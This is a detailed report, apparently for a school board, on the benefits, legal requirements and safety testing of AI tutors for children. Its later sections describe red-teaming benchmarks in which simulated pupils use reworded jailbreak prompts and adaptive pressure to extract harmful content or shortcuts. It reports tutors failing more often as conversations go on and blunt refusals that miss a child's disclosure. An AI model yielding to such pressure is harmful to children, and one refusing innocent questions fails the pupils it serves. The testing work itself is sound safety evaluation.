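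Other results are better. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students gained 0.32 standard deviations on assessments they took without AI, mostly supervised written exams. Rori, the WhatsApp maths tutor, raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations in eleven Ghanaian schools that gave it two sessions a week, according to Oreopoulos and Low's summary of an earlier trial. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a gain of 0.33 for British pupils revising for GCSE science exams, usually taken at 16. But 31% of the 929 pupils who began that trial missed the final test, and more of them were from the group without the tutor. If the keenest pupils in that group were the ones who missed it, the true gain is smaller.

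### Patience

Companies often advertise patience as an advantage of AI tutors over human teachers. Nectir's *Landmark Study Shows Significant Impact of AI Course Assistants on Student Success* describes assistants that "never tire, never judge, and never lose patience". Software doesn't get frustrated by repeated requests for help, but the pupil benefits only if the tutor keeps teaching instead of eventually supplying the answer, which teaches very little.

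In Sierra Leone, 76% of Gemini's messages were guiding questions and only 2% were direct solutions, but the pupils seldom pressed for answers. *SAFETUTORS* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tutors in generated conversations where a simulated pupil pushes harder and harder for shortcuts in maths, physics or chemistry. Teaching failures rose from 17.7% in single exchanges to 77.8% in these longer conversations. In the paper's example of such a failure, a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, and the tutor replies that it is 5 and writes out the whole solution. A better tutor would ask the pupil to put 2 into the equation and see what happens.

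Ten of the eleven models in that test were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and none was a finished school product, so the percentages won't apply to a particular tutor. The direction of the results is still worrying, because a discouraged pupil is likely to push in this way. One pupil in Tennessee told Khanmigo, in Oreopoulos and Low's paraphrase, to hand over an answer because there was no point in redoing a question already marked wrong. That child may not need another patient hint. None of these researchers measured whether a tutor's patience helps children learn, so the board should treat patience as a selling point rather than a proven benefit until somebody does.

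### Engagement and dependence

Young children sometimes use AI tutors very little. Stanford researchers studied an AI reading tutor in two districts that expected pupils to complete two 30-minute sessions a week. Pupils averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. K-12 Dive reports that the pupils who did use it were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to receive special education.

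A vendor can make engagement look better by choosing an easier target. In the Arizona project that Barshay describes, half of 6,000 middle-school pupils solved at least two problems a week on Goblins, a maths site with an AI tutor. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

An increase in the minutes pupils spend using a tutor is poor evidence of benefit. The Arizona pupils who practised more scored higher, but keen pupils may practise more and score higher anyway. In Tennessee, pupils who mastered more skills each week made more progress, but once Oreopoulos and Low took that into account, the number of chats with Khanmigo did not predict progress. In an earlier study that they cite, human tutors got elementary pupils to use a reading platform more, but the pupils' achievement did not rise.

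Heavy use of an AI tutor can even be evidence of harm. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier experiment in which high-school pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams without it. A version restricted to tutoring-style guidance avoided the loss. Unrestricted access would have looked like a success on a usage chart, even though the pupils had come to depend on the tool for work they needed to learn to do themselves.

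Dependence can also be emotional. Hazra and colleagues list attachment to the tutor as a risk because it may displace the human relationships that children learn from. Goblins lets pupils talk aloud with a cartoon of their own teacher. The lead researcher thinks the cartoon made pupils want to use the tutor, but a feature like that could also lead a lonely child to become attached to it. Emma, the girl in the Google lawsuit, allegedly sent and received thousands of messages a month, which most dashboards would count as high engagement. The board should ask for scores on tests that pupils take without the tutor, and for the number of pupils who use it late at night or for hours at a time.

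### Which alternative the board should assume

If pupils would otherwise have ordinary lessons with no tutor, the board can count the tutor's whole effect on learning as a benefit, but must also count every failure against it. If they would otherwise use practice software, the Tennessee results suggest that the extra benefit may be close to zero.

A pupil usually learns more from a human tutor than from software. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year and costs several thousand dollars per pupil. The Khan Academy licence cost about $15. At $3,000 per pupil, the district could pay for one child's tutor or 200 licences. The licences would produce more learning in total, since 200 pupils gaining 0.07 standard deviations each add up to far more than one pupil gaining 0.3. But a child who is two years behind may need the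 larger gain, and some evidence suggests that such children depend more on people. Gurung, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite early findings that tutoring that combines a human with AI helps weaker pupils more than stronger ones.

AI has matched human tutors in narrower settings. In *StudentBench* (2026), adults preparing for the GRE, an American test for entry to postgraduate study, learned as much from AI tutors as from human ones. They had an exam to take, so motivation was probably not the problem it was in Tennessee. In a British trial with the maths platform Eedi, pupils also did at least as well with AI as with human tutors, but a person checked the AI's messages before pupils saw them.

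The last alternative is a general chatbot at home, which many teenagers already use for schoolwork. Studies disagree about its effect on learning. The GPT-4 experiment found that unrestricted use harmed learning, but Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that undergraduates with an ordinary chatbot scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they then took without it, and the gain was still there a week later. The GPT-4 experiment is probably the better guide to homework because it studied high-school students, while the undergraduates were older and were studying an unfamiliar topic in a supervised session.

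### The risk from human staff

Human tutors can also harm children, and a fair comparison has to count this. A commonly cited US estimate is that one pupil in ten experiences sexual misconduct by school staff before graduating. Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB (2024), traces this estimate to an analysis by the researcher Charol Shakeshaft in the early 2000s. A newer survey of 6,600 recent high-school graduates found a similar total, 11.7%. Most of that group had received sexual comments, and only about 1% of all respondents reported abuse involving physical contact, according to the podcast One in Ten.

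The figure therefore depends heavily on the definition. Local News Matters describes the same one in ten as children "targeted for grooming", which is narrower than misconduct. Grant, Haverland and Kalbfleisch (2023), in *Title IX Policy Implementation and Sexual Harassment Prevalence in K-12 Schools*, found that 13.4% of 511 young adults thought sexual harassment in their old school district had been moderate or high. That result measures opinions of a district and includes harassment by other pupils. Jeglic, one of the researchers behind the newer survey, points out that official complaints would give far too low a figure, since Shakeshaft found that only 6% of affected pupils made a formal report.

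Rates also vary between countries. *Prevalence of school related violence in seven countries* measures violence by teachers, not sexual abuse specifically, and reports rates from about 1% in Honduras to more than 60% in Kenya. An American district and a Kenyan one should not assume the same risk from human teachers when they evaluate an AI tutor.

As a rough comparison, if 1% of pupils suffer contact abuse over 13 years of school, that is about one pupil in 1,300 each year. An AI tutor that fails once in a million conversations, with 200 conversations per pupil each year, would fail about one pupil in 5,000 annually. The AI's figure is lower, but the two aren't directly comparable. The AI's failure rate is invented for illustration, and it counts replies that *could* contribute to harm, while the survey counts abuse that happened. The survey also covers every adult a child meets at school.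 A single human tutor who works with small groups in an open room should pose much less risk than all those adults together.

An AI tutor removes this risk only if it replaces an adult. In both Sierra Leone and Tennessee, a staff member still ran the sessions, so pupils faced any risk from staff as well as any from the software. If the district would otherwise hire a hundred new tutors, it can count the risk it avoids by not hiring them, but it should also count what the children would lose. A good human tutor may notice that a child has stopped eating, or be the person the child finally confides in.

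### Whether a school tutor displaces riskier chatbots

One argument for a school tutor is that children will use chatbots anyway, so a supervised one will draw them away from something worse. This is plausible for homework, but none of the studies described here shows pupils giving up a consumer chatbot because their school supplied a tutor.

The closest evidence is about a different kind of displacement. In Liu and colleagues' trial, students participated less in their existing course activities, and those who used the tutor were more likely than non-users to report asking their instructors fewer questions. If children respond in the same way, the tutor would displace conversations with teachers, which are among the safest they have. Low use is also a problem for the argument, because a child who spends two minutes a week with a reading tutor can't have given up much else. And a maths tutor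 isn't an obvious substitute for a chatbot that a teenager consults about a break-up.

The argument can still succeed if enough pupils switch. The change in expected failures is

(tutor conversations × tutor's failure rate) − (chatbot conversations replaced × chatbot's failure rate).

Suppose the tutor fails once in a million conversations and a consumer chatbot five times in a million. A million conversations with the tutor add one expected failure, so to break even they must replace 200,000 chatbot conversations, or one for every five tutor conversations. The district could estimate how many they replace by offering the tutor to randomly chosen schools and then asking pupils in all its schools how often they use other chatbots. Until it has that evidence, it should assume that the tutor replaces none.

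### Recording the benefit

The table below has a blank column for the district's own figures. The benefit should be the average over all pupils who are offered the tutor, including those who ignore it. If a vendor supplies only the effect on pupils who take part, the district can multiply that effect by the share of pupils who take part. In the second year in Tennessee, that gives 0.14 × 0.6, or about 0.08. An average over all pupils already reflects low use, so multiplying it by that share would count low use twice.

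| Question | Tennessee, Khanmigo | Sierra Leone, Gemini | This district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which alternative does the figure assume? | Usual remedial maths, often with practice software | Ordinary maths lessons | |
| What is the benefit per pupil offered the tutor? | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year | 0.26 standard deviations over eight weeks | |
| What share of pupils use it, and how much? | 96% tried it; the median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | 69% reached 12 hours | |
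| Who gains most? | No clear difference between groups | Pupils who were already stronger at maths | |

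## Checking the legal requirements

Before the board debates what failure rate to accept, it should check whether the law already sets one. None of the main rules on AI and children in England, the United States, the European Union or Australia states a numerical limit. Some require "reasonable" measures, others require "effective" prevention, and New York's new law appears to allow no failures.

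| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires on severe harm | Applies from | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's product safety standards | Nobody by law; written for suppliers to schools | Keep harmful content from pupils "effectively and reliably"; alert safeguarding staff | 19 January 2026 (current version) | No regulator |
| UK Online Safety Act | Services that search live websites or let users share content | "Proportionate steps", plus "highly effective" age checks for the worst content | July 2025 for the main child-safety duties | Ofcom, the communications regulator |
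| New York's S9051B | Businesses that provide chatbots to people in New York | No sexually explicit outputs, and none that promote or facilitate self-harm | 1 January 2027 | State attorney general |
| California's SB 1119 | Providers of companion chatbots in California | "Reasonable measures" to prevent similar outputs; a crisis protocol | 1 July 2027 for most duties | Public prosecutors; injured children can also sue |
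| US children's privacy rule | Online services that collect data from children under 13 | Nothing; it limits the use of data | 22 April 2026 for most of the latest changes | Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general |
| EU AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI, including some AI for education | Reduce the remaining risk until it is "acceptable" | 2 December 2027 for the education duties | National authorities |
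| Australia's online safety codes | Online services, including AI companion chatbots | Protect children from sexual and self-harm material | 9 March 2026 for the chatbot duties | eSafety Commissioner |

### England's standards for AI in schools

The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards for AI in English schools, fits the board's problem most closely. The products it covers include personal tutors and chatbots. The department wrote it mainly for suppliers and expects them to take responsibility for any part of the product that another company built.

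The standards have no legal force of their own. *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'* (Chantler-Hicks) calls them "non-statutory", and no regulator can fine a vendor for ignoring them. But schools must by law have regard to *Keeping Children Safe in Education*, the government's safeguarding guidance, and the department presents the standards as helping them comply with it. A school that buys a tutor that doesn't meet the standards hasn't automatically broken the law, but if a pupil came to harm, the school would have to explain why it had thought the tutor safe enough.

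The filtering has to work throughout a conversation, which matters because safeguards can weaken as the conversation goes on. It also has to handle misspellings and other languages, and to cover a pupil's own phone when the pupil uses a school account.

A tutor should also recognise a disclosure and alert the school's safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The vendor has to collect that person's contact details and confirm them before switching the tutor on. But contact details go out of date, as allegedly happened in Emma's case, so a school would do better to repeat the check every term.

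The sections the department added in January 2026 go further than most laws. They list signs of distress that a tutor should detect, including mentions of suicide, phrases such as "no one will help", surges in night-time use and repeated refusals to end a session. Depending on the signs, the tutor should alert the safeguarding lead or point the pupil to support. It should always direct a distressed pupil to human help and never suggest secrecy.

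The department also wants to stop pupils becoming attached to the software. It tells developers to avoid flattery, human-like characters and statements such as "I think", and to set time limits that only staff can override. A tutor shouldn't invite pupils to talk about personal matters. If these measures work, fewer conversations will be risky, but a child who does confide in the tutor may be no safer.

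The department expects "sufficient" testing with a realistic range of users, repeated for each new version before release, but it doesn't define "sufficient". A vendor could claim to have met the standard after either 300 or 300,000 test conversations without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 in 100 in the first case and 1 in 100,000 in the second.

Some tutors also fall under the Online Safety Act, which does have legal force. The department explains that the Act covers generative AI services that search live websites or let users share content with other users. A closed maths tutor may do neither, but a general chatbot that searches the web is covered. Its provider has to assess the risks to children and use highly effective age checks to keep them from pornography and from content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Ofcom can fine a company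 up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### New York's ban on unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026. Its title refers to AI companions, but the definition in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". AI tutors fit this definition. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) found no ruling or regulation that settles how far the definition reaches, so a vendor could still contest this reading.

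The law exempts chatbots offered solely for customer service, for a business's internal use, or for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance". Education isn't on the list. The last exemption, which a vendor might claim by arguing that algebra help is technical assistance, applies only if the chatbot "is unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". A general chatbot with a study mode would fail that test, and a narrow tutor might too, because most narrow tutors can reply to an off-topic message, if only to steer the pupil back to the lesson.

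A vendor that tried to qualify by limiting its tutor to algebra, for example, could make it more dangerous, because the tutor couldn't respond to a pupil who mentioned suicide. The safest design would probably stop the model from answering and have separate software show a fixed message and alert a member of staff. It is unclear whether that message counts as a response.

New York's legislators can't easily claim they overlooked tutors. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* (2026), a lobbying memo from an employers' group, warned in May that an earlier draft would cover school tutors and had no exemption for education. Before passing the bill, the legislature removed two other provisions the group had opposed, a ban on words such as "I" and a right for injured people to sue, but it did not add an exemption for education.

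The law binds the "operator", the business that provides the chatbot to the user, which most likely means the vendor. A public school district probably isn't an operator, since the law defines operators as forms of business, but a district's lawyer should confirm this if the district builds its own tutor from another company's model. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025), another New York bill, signed in December 2025, would require public bodies, including school districts, to disclose details of their AI use.

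S9051B bans twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18 and for anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked. The banned features include outputs that promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, sexually explicit outputs, and encouragement to keep secrets or avoid getting help. The ban applies "at any point" in an interaction and makes no exception for vendors that took reasonable care, so on a literal reading, one prohibited reply in a billion conversations breaks the law.

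A vendor could dispute that reading by arguing that a single freak reply is a malfunction, since the law bans "design features" that generate such outputs. No court has considered the point. The penalty is "up to" $25,000 per violation, so if every failure counted as one violation, a vendor whose tutor failed ten times in 10 million conversations could owe as much as $250,000. The attorney general can choose which cases to bring, and in practice those choices may matter more than the law's literal wording. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) describes an earlier version of the law as written in partnership with the attorney general, Letitia James, so her office is likely to take an interest.

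Several of the bans would affect ordinary teaching. A chatbot may not imply that it has a professional relationship with the user, so "I'm your maths tutor" might be unlawful. The Business Council gave the example of a tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer", which could count as a personal opinion. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, as saying it was "unclear where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The board should ask the vendor what it has changed for New York, and whether the changes make the tutor worse at teaching.

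The ban on memory creates a more serious difficulty. It prohibits a chatbot from using information about a child's health or personal life acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. This makes it harder for software to exploit a child's secrets, but it may also stop a tutor from noticing that a pupil has mentioned skipping meals every day for a fortnight, the kind of pattern a tutor should report under England's standards. A vendor serving both New York and England might keep the tutor's memory off and use a separate monitoring program to look for patterns, though New York's regulators haven't approved that arrangement.

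S9051B bans harmful outputs but doesn't require a chatbot to recognise a child in danger or tell anyone, so it largely doesn't cover missed disclosures. New York's earlier law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to find ways to detect signs of suicidal thinking (WSHU, 2025). But the Business Council says that law covers only systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, which would leave out most tutors. A New York school should therefore write a duty to alert staff into its contract.

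The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Bot Mutiny found one news report that gave June 2027, but Levy, LaCasse and the text of the bill all support January. The governor could still change details through later "chapter amendments", according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026).

### California's two chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Coverage depends on what the software can do, regardless of what its makers intended. A general chatbot with a study mode is probably covered. A fractions tutor that forgets each pupil after ten messages probably isn't, but a tutor with a friendly cartoon face and a long memory might be. The law has no general exemption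 for education.

SB 243 requires every companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and for referring users to crisis services. In September 2026 California added SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires an operator to assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and to take measures that "reasonably mitigate" them. The law sets no yearly deadline, although GovBuddy's summary describes the assessment as annual. Tying assessments to releases suits software that can change overnight, but a vendor could dispute whether an update was substantial.

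SB 1119 exempts colleges that offer a chatbot exclusively in educational settings but not schools that do the same, which weakens any argument that the legislature meant to leave school tutors out. The bill defines an operator as anyone who "makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state", which could be the vendor, the district or both. A California district should specify in its contract who will carry out the operator's duties.

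From 1 July 2027, operators that admit children will have to take "reasonable measures" to stop their chatbots encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual material, attempting to diagnose a child, or discouraging the child from telling an appropriate adult about a danger. By default, a child will be limited to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent will be able to change these limits. Long-term memory will also be off by default, except for information needed to keep the child safe. This exception makes the law more sensible than New York's blanket wording, because it lets a vendor use earlier warning signs to protect a child.

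Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but the law's text doesn't always require this. When an operator finds a credible and imminent threat, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to reach a crisis helpline, or do both. On a school account with no linked parent, a helpline button could be enough, and the law doesn't require the operator to tell the school. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years, but these steps come too late to protect that child.

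The law also requires independent audits, but a school can't rely on them yet. The first are due by 1 January 2029, or before a chatbot's public release if that is later, and then every two years. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, and this exemption probably covers most companies that specialise in school tutors. Even after an audit, the public will see only a high-level summary. The auditor checks whether the operator has suitable policies and follows them, and describes how the operator tested its safeguards, but doesn't have to estimate how often the chatbot fails. A district that wants to see the risk assessment or the full audit should ask before it signs a contract.

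Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 per affected child for each intentional one. A Californian child who suffers actual harm can also sue. Complying with SB 1119 doesn't release an operator from duties under other laws.

### Federal, European and Australian rules

By July 2026, 12 American states, including California and New York, had passed some form of chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse. The example district needs to check its own state's law, since there is no comparable federal law. Levy reported in late October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI and that President Trump had warned states not to regulate it either. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors but would not set an acceptable failure rate.

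The main federal law that already applies to AI tutors for younger children is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). A company must get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from children under 13 if its service is aimed at them or it knows they use it. The Federal Trade Commission has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf when the data serves only an educational purpose. Its amended rule, which most companies had to follow by 22 April 2026, requires separate consent for many disclosures to other companies and forbids keeping children's data indefinitely.

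COPPA sets no standard for how a tutor handles self-harm or sexual content, but it affects how well anyone can measure failures in those areas. A vendor needs transcripts to count failures, and the COPPA rule requires a written policy on how long the vendor keeps them. If the vendor deletes conversations after 30 days, nobody can check them for missed disclosures when a problem emerges months later. The district should agree with the vendor on a retention period long enough for safety checks and restrict who can read the transcripts.

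The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it evaluates what pupils have learned, including when the results steer their further learning. Many AI tutors do this when they use a pupil's answers to choose the next exercise. A chatbot that only answers questions may fall outside the category, so two products that look alike to a pupil could be subject to different rules. European lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties for high-risk education systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has also prohibited all AI tutors from exploiting vulnerabilities due to a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

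The Act also bans the use in schools of systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, with an exception for safety. England's standards expect software to detect distress, and doing so by checking a pupil's typed words for signs of suicidal thinking should therefore be lawful. A vendor that analyses pupils' voices needs specific legal advice.

Australia's codes have applied to AI companion chatbots since 9 March 2026. Companies must assess the risk that a chatbot will give children sexual material or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and must protect children from such material. How far the codes apply to a narrow school tutor depends on what the tutor can produce. The eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

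### How close lawmakers came to setting a rate

A 2025 California bill, AB 1064, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required something close to absolute prevention. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or having sexual interactions with them. No vendor can prove that a language model will never give a particular reply, so the bill might have amounted to a ban on general chatbots for children.

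The drafts of SB 1119 moved in the same direction. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) summarised the late-June version as requiring measures that "prevent" harmful behaviour and a protocol to mitigate "any risk" of suicide content. The signed law requires "reasonable measures to prevent" and covers "any material risk". The June version also required operators to assess the likelihood of harm. The signed law requires them to summarise their evaluation results but does not require an estimate of likelihood. Such an estimate would have been the closest thing in American law to the failure rate the board needs.

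The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a numerical threshold. Providers of high-risk systems must test them against "probabilistic thresholds" they define beforehand, and consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The provider makes that judgement, though a regulator can challenge it later. From December 2027, a European school could reasonably ask its vendor which thresholds it chose and why.

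Lawmakers have some good reasons not to set a numerical limit. Nobody yet knows how often children have risky conversations with tutors, and one rate would hardly suit both a fractions exercise and a general chatbot. A vendor already below a legal limit might also stop making cheap improvements. But without a limit, a school can follow every rule and still not know whether its tutor is safe enough.

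### What negligence law adds

When a statute doesn't settle how much safety is enough, a court may have to decide after a child has been hurt. In a negligence case, the family generally has to show that the school or vendor owed the child a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in its position, and so caused the harm. Schools owe their pupils this duty. New York courts expect them to take the care that a parent of ordinary prudence would take in comparable circumstances, and English courts have used a similar standard.

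A duty of reasonable care allows some risk to remain. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a ball hit out of an English cricket ground injured a woman in the road. Balls had reached the road only about six times in thirty years, and Britain's highest court decided that the club hadn't been negligent in continuing to play without further precautions. But in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, decided in December 1950, the same court had held that an employer should have given goggles to a worker with only one good eye, because an accident could leave him blind. A small chance of grave harm to a vulnerable person can therefore justify a precaution that others wouldn't need. A school that knows a pupil has recently been suicidal should consider the tutor's risks to that pupil separately, even if the tutor is safe enough for the rest of the class.

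The American judge Learned Hand put the comparison into a formula in 1947. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that paying someone to read alerts at weekends costs the district $20,000 a year and would prevent one grave injury every hundred years. P is then 0.01 a year, and going without the weekend reader is negligent if the loss is worth more than $2 million. Courts seldom do the sum so explicitly, and few juries would welcome it, but the formula shows why a school needs at least a rough failure rate to defend its choices. ALARP is stricter, since it can require a precaution that costs somewhat more than it gains.

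A school that buys an AI tutor from a vendor may still be legally responsible for the teaching. *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013) concerned a ten-year-old girl who suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by a contractor. The UK Supreme Court decided that the education authority had a duty to ensure that whoever it engaged for the lesson taught with care. An English family could argue that a school has the same duty when a vendor's software teaches part of a maths lesson. No British court is known to have accepted that argument, and software differs from a swimming teacher in ways that might matter. American families face another obstacle, because many states give public school districts partial immunity from lawsuits.

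The official rules matter in these cases even where nobody can enforce them directly. A family's lawyer could use England's standards as evidence of what a careful vendor or school would have done. In many American states, breaking a law designed to protect people like the victim can itself establish negligence. The recent laws and lawsuits also make it much harder for a school to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the danger.

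Under product liability law, a family may be able to sue the vendor over a defective product without proving carelessness. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let such claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a boy's death, but the decision didn't establish that the product was defective. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. Its test, another one without a numerical threshold, is whether the product gave the safety that people are entitled to expect.

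It is probably better for the board to write down a tolerable rate, with its reasons and safeguards, after taking local legal advice. Without a record, the district would struggle to prove that it had weighed the danger, compared alternatives and paid for sensible precautions. Some lawyers may still advise against writing the rate down, because of the real legal risk that a family could use it to show a jury that the district had accepted in advance that a child might be hurt.

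The board should also check the licence for terms that make the district pay for the vendor's failures. New York's new law voids any contract term that shifts liability for violating the law onto someone in exchange for using the chatbot. A district elsewhere may have to negotiate that protection.

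## Testing the tutor with simulated pupils

England's standards call for "sufficient" testing but don't define it, so the example district's board will have to judge a vendor's tests for itself. A vendor can't wait for real children in crisis to try out its tutor, so its testers have to write what such a child might say, or have a second AI system play the child, and then count how often the tutor responds badly.

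### Writing the child's messages

Testers usually start from a list of dangers, such as the board's working list of failures, and write messages (prompts) for each one. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) took 200 prompts from collections researchers use to provoke AI systems and reworded them for children aged 7 to 12 or 13 to 17. Such prompts help show what a determined teenager could get out of a tutor, but they are less informative about how it would respond to a nine-year-old who means no harm.

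*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) introduces KIDBench, a test with 500 prompts for ages 7 to 11. The prompts are based on online posts in which parents, teachers and childcare workers described what children ask. They fall into ten categories, including self-harm, family problems and harmless questions. A child psychologist and another reviewer with psychological training thought the situations were realistic.

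Arif and colleagues sent the prompts to 13 language models, and another model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for qualities such as safety, emotional support and suitability for the age group. When nothing suggested that a child was writing, the models' average scores ranged from 2.74 to 3.31. Adding a clue to the message, such as a mention of a school friend, raised scores by 0.89 points on average. Stating in the instructions that the user was aged 7 to 11 raised them by 1.67 points.

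Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* describes a similar effect in tests by KORA, the research group cited in Emma's lawsuit. The tests covered 25 kinds of risk, and on average models failed in nearly half of the scenarios. When KORA told the models the child's age, all 32 improved, by 26 points on average.

A school knows its pupils' ages, so the board should ask whether the vendor's instructions state them. But the gain in safety is probably smaller than these averages suggest, because KIDBench also rewards simple wording and KORA's scores for psychological and emotional safety rose by only 14 points.

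Some failures show up only if testers think of the right situation. Arif and colleagues examined 65 replies to prompts in which a parent or relative might be the person hurting the child. About a quarter told the child to go to a parent or relative, without ruling out the one who might be responsible. Fewer than a third clearly suggested an adult who wasn't implicated. A filter for harmful language would not catch this failure, because "talk to your parents" is usually good advice.

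The simulated pupils should also raise each danger in several ways: in a plain statement, in a misspelt one, and in a hint like one a child might drop into a fractions lesson, such as "won't matter after friday anyway". A district should test in its pupils' home languages too. When Arif and colleagues translated their prompts, several of the smaller models did much worse in Urdu than in English.

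### Playing out whole conversations

A tester can script all of the child's messages in advance, or have a second AI system write each one after reading the tutor's last reply. A script gives every product the same test, but it can't adapt to the tutor's replies, whereas a real child who gets a refusal may rephrase the question, plead or change the subject.

*EduZone* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods with single messages, using ten language models. The simulated user was a pupil or teacher who pursued a hidden purpose under the pretext of schoolwork. A judge model placed each reply at one of four levels: refusal, safe help, risky help with a warning, or risky help without one. Either kind of risky help counted as a failure.

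| Share that failed | Single message | Scripted conversation | Adaptive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All risks | 29.9% | 38.3% | 53.6% |
| Harmful content | 14.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% |

The harmful-content figures matter most to the board, because much of the overall failure rate comes from cheating and from explanations too difficult for the pupil. Even the harmful-content category includes bad language as well as self-harm and sexual material. Across all risks and settings, the best model failed 11% of the time and the worst 63%.

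The failure rate rises in longer conversations partly because of how Park and colleagues counted failures. A single risky reply failed the whole conversation, so longer conversations had more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent 15% chance of failing, five replies have a 56% chance of including at least one failure, even though the software never gets worse. But the scripted conversations were long too, and they failed far less often than the adaptive ones. The simulated user's ability to adapt probably explains much of that difference.

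KIDBench found less serious problems. Arif and colleagues had one model play a child aged 7 to 11 who asked five innocent but increasingly awkward questions. The weaker models' replies got worse as the conversation went on, while the stronger models' replies stayed fairly steady. The decline came mainly from blunt refusals and less emotional support, and harmful content did not generally increase. Stating the child's age raised the scores but did not significantly slow the decline.

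The two results are compatible, because one simulated user was trying to extract something harmful and the other was mostly curious. A district needs to test with both kinds of user, because a blunt refusal may be the right response to a teenager seeking harmful material but could cause the tutor to miss a disclosure from a child who is hinting at abuse.

Hazra and colleagues' SafeTutors test, which found the steep rise in failures when pupils pressed for shortcuts, shows that testing with single messages can understate or overstate a tutor's failures. It used 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations in which the pupil wrote five to eight messages. The steep rise was in a category covering excessive trust in the tutor, dependence and emotional attachment, while failures involving false or misleading information fell from about 61% in single questions to 12% in conversations. Larger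 models weren't reliably safer. In single questions, the largest of four related models did better than the smallest on 17 of 33 measures and worse on 14. Nearly all of these failures harm learning but would not count as catastrophic, so they bear more on the tutor's everyday benefit than on its catastrophic risk.

A simulated child only approximates a real one. AI systems often refuse to write distressing messages, so Arif and colleagues altered theirs so that it wouldn't refuse. Three people then rated 100 of its messages and found 70% clearly childlike, 26% slightly off and 4% not childlike. A five-message conversation also covers only a few minutes, whereas Emma allegedly exchanged thousands of messages a month. Testers can get a little closer to such prolonged use by keeping the same account for several weeks with its memory switched on.

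### Repeating each prompt

Because a language model's replies vary, testers have to try each prompt many times. If a tutor answers a prompt dangerously one time in ten, a single try will usually look fine, but the chance that 30 tries all look fine is only about 4%.

Arif and colleagues avoided this randomness by making each model always choose the most likely next piece of text. That makes a test easier to repeat, but it hides the unusual replies that some pupils will get. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute often run the same prompt several times to see both the usual behaviour and the exceptions, according to its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*.

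A vendor that repeats a prompt learns more about how the tutor handles that situation, but nothing about how it handles others. If the vendor runs ten prompts a hundred times each, it can report 1,000 conversations, but it has tested the tutor in only ten situations.

### Scoring the replies and checking the judge

Clinicians can recognise subtle mistakes in a tutor's replies, but they are expensive and tire after a few hundred transcripts. Vendors and researchers therefore often use a judge model, which reads the conversation and applies written scoring rules to decide which replies failed. To find out how far they can trust it, they compare its scores with those people give to a sample of the same replies.

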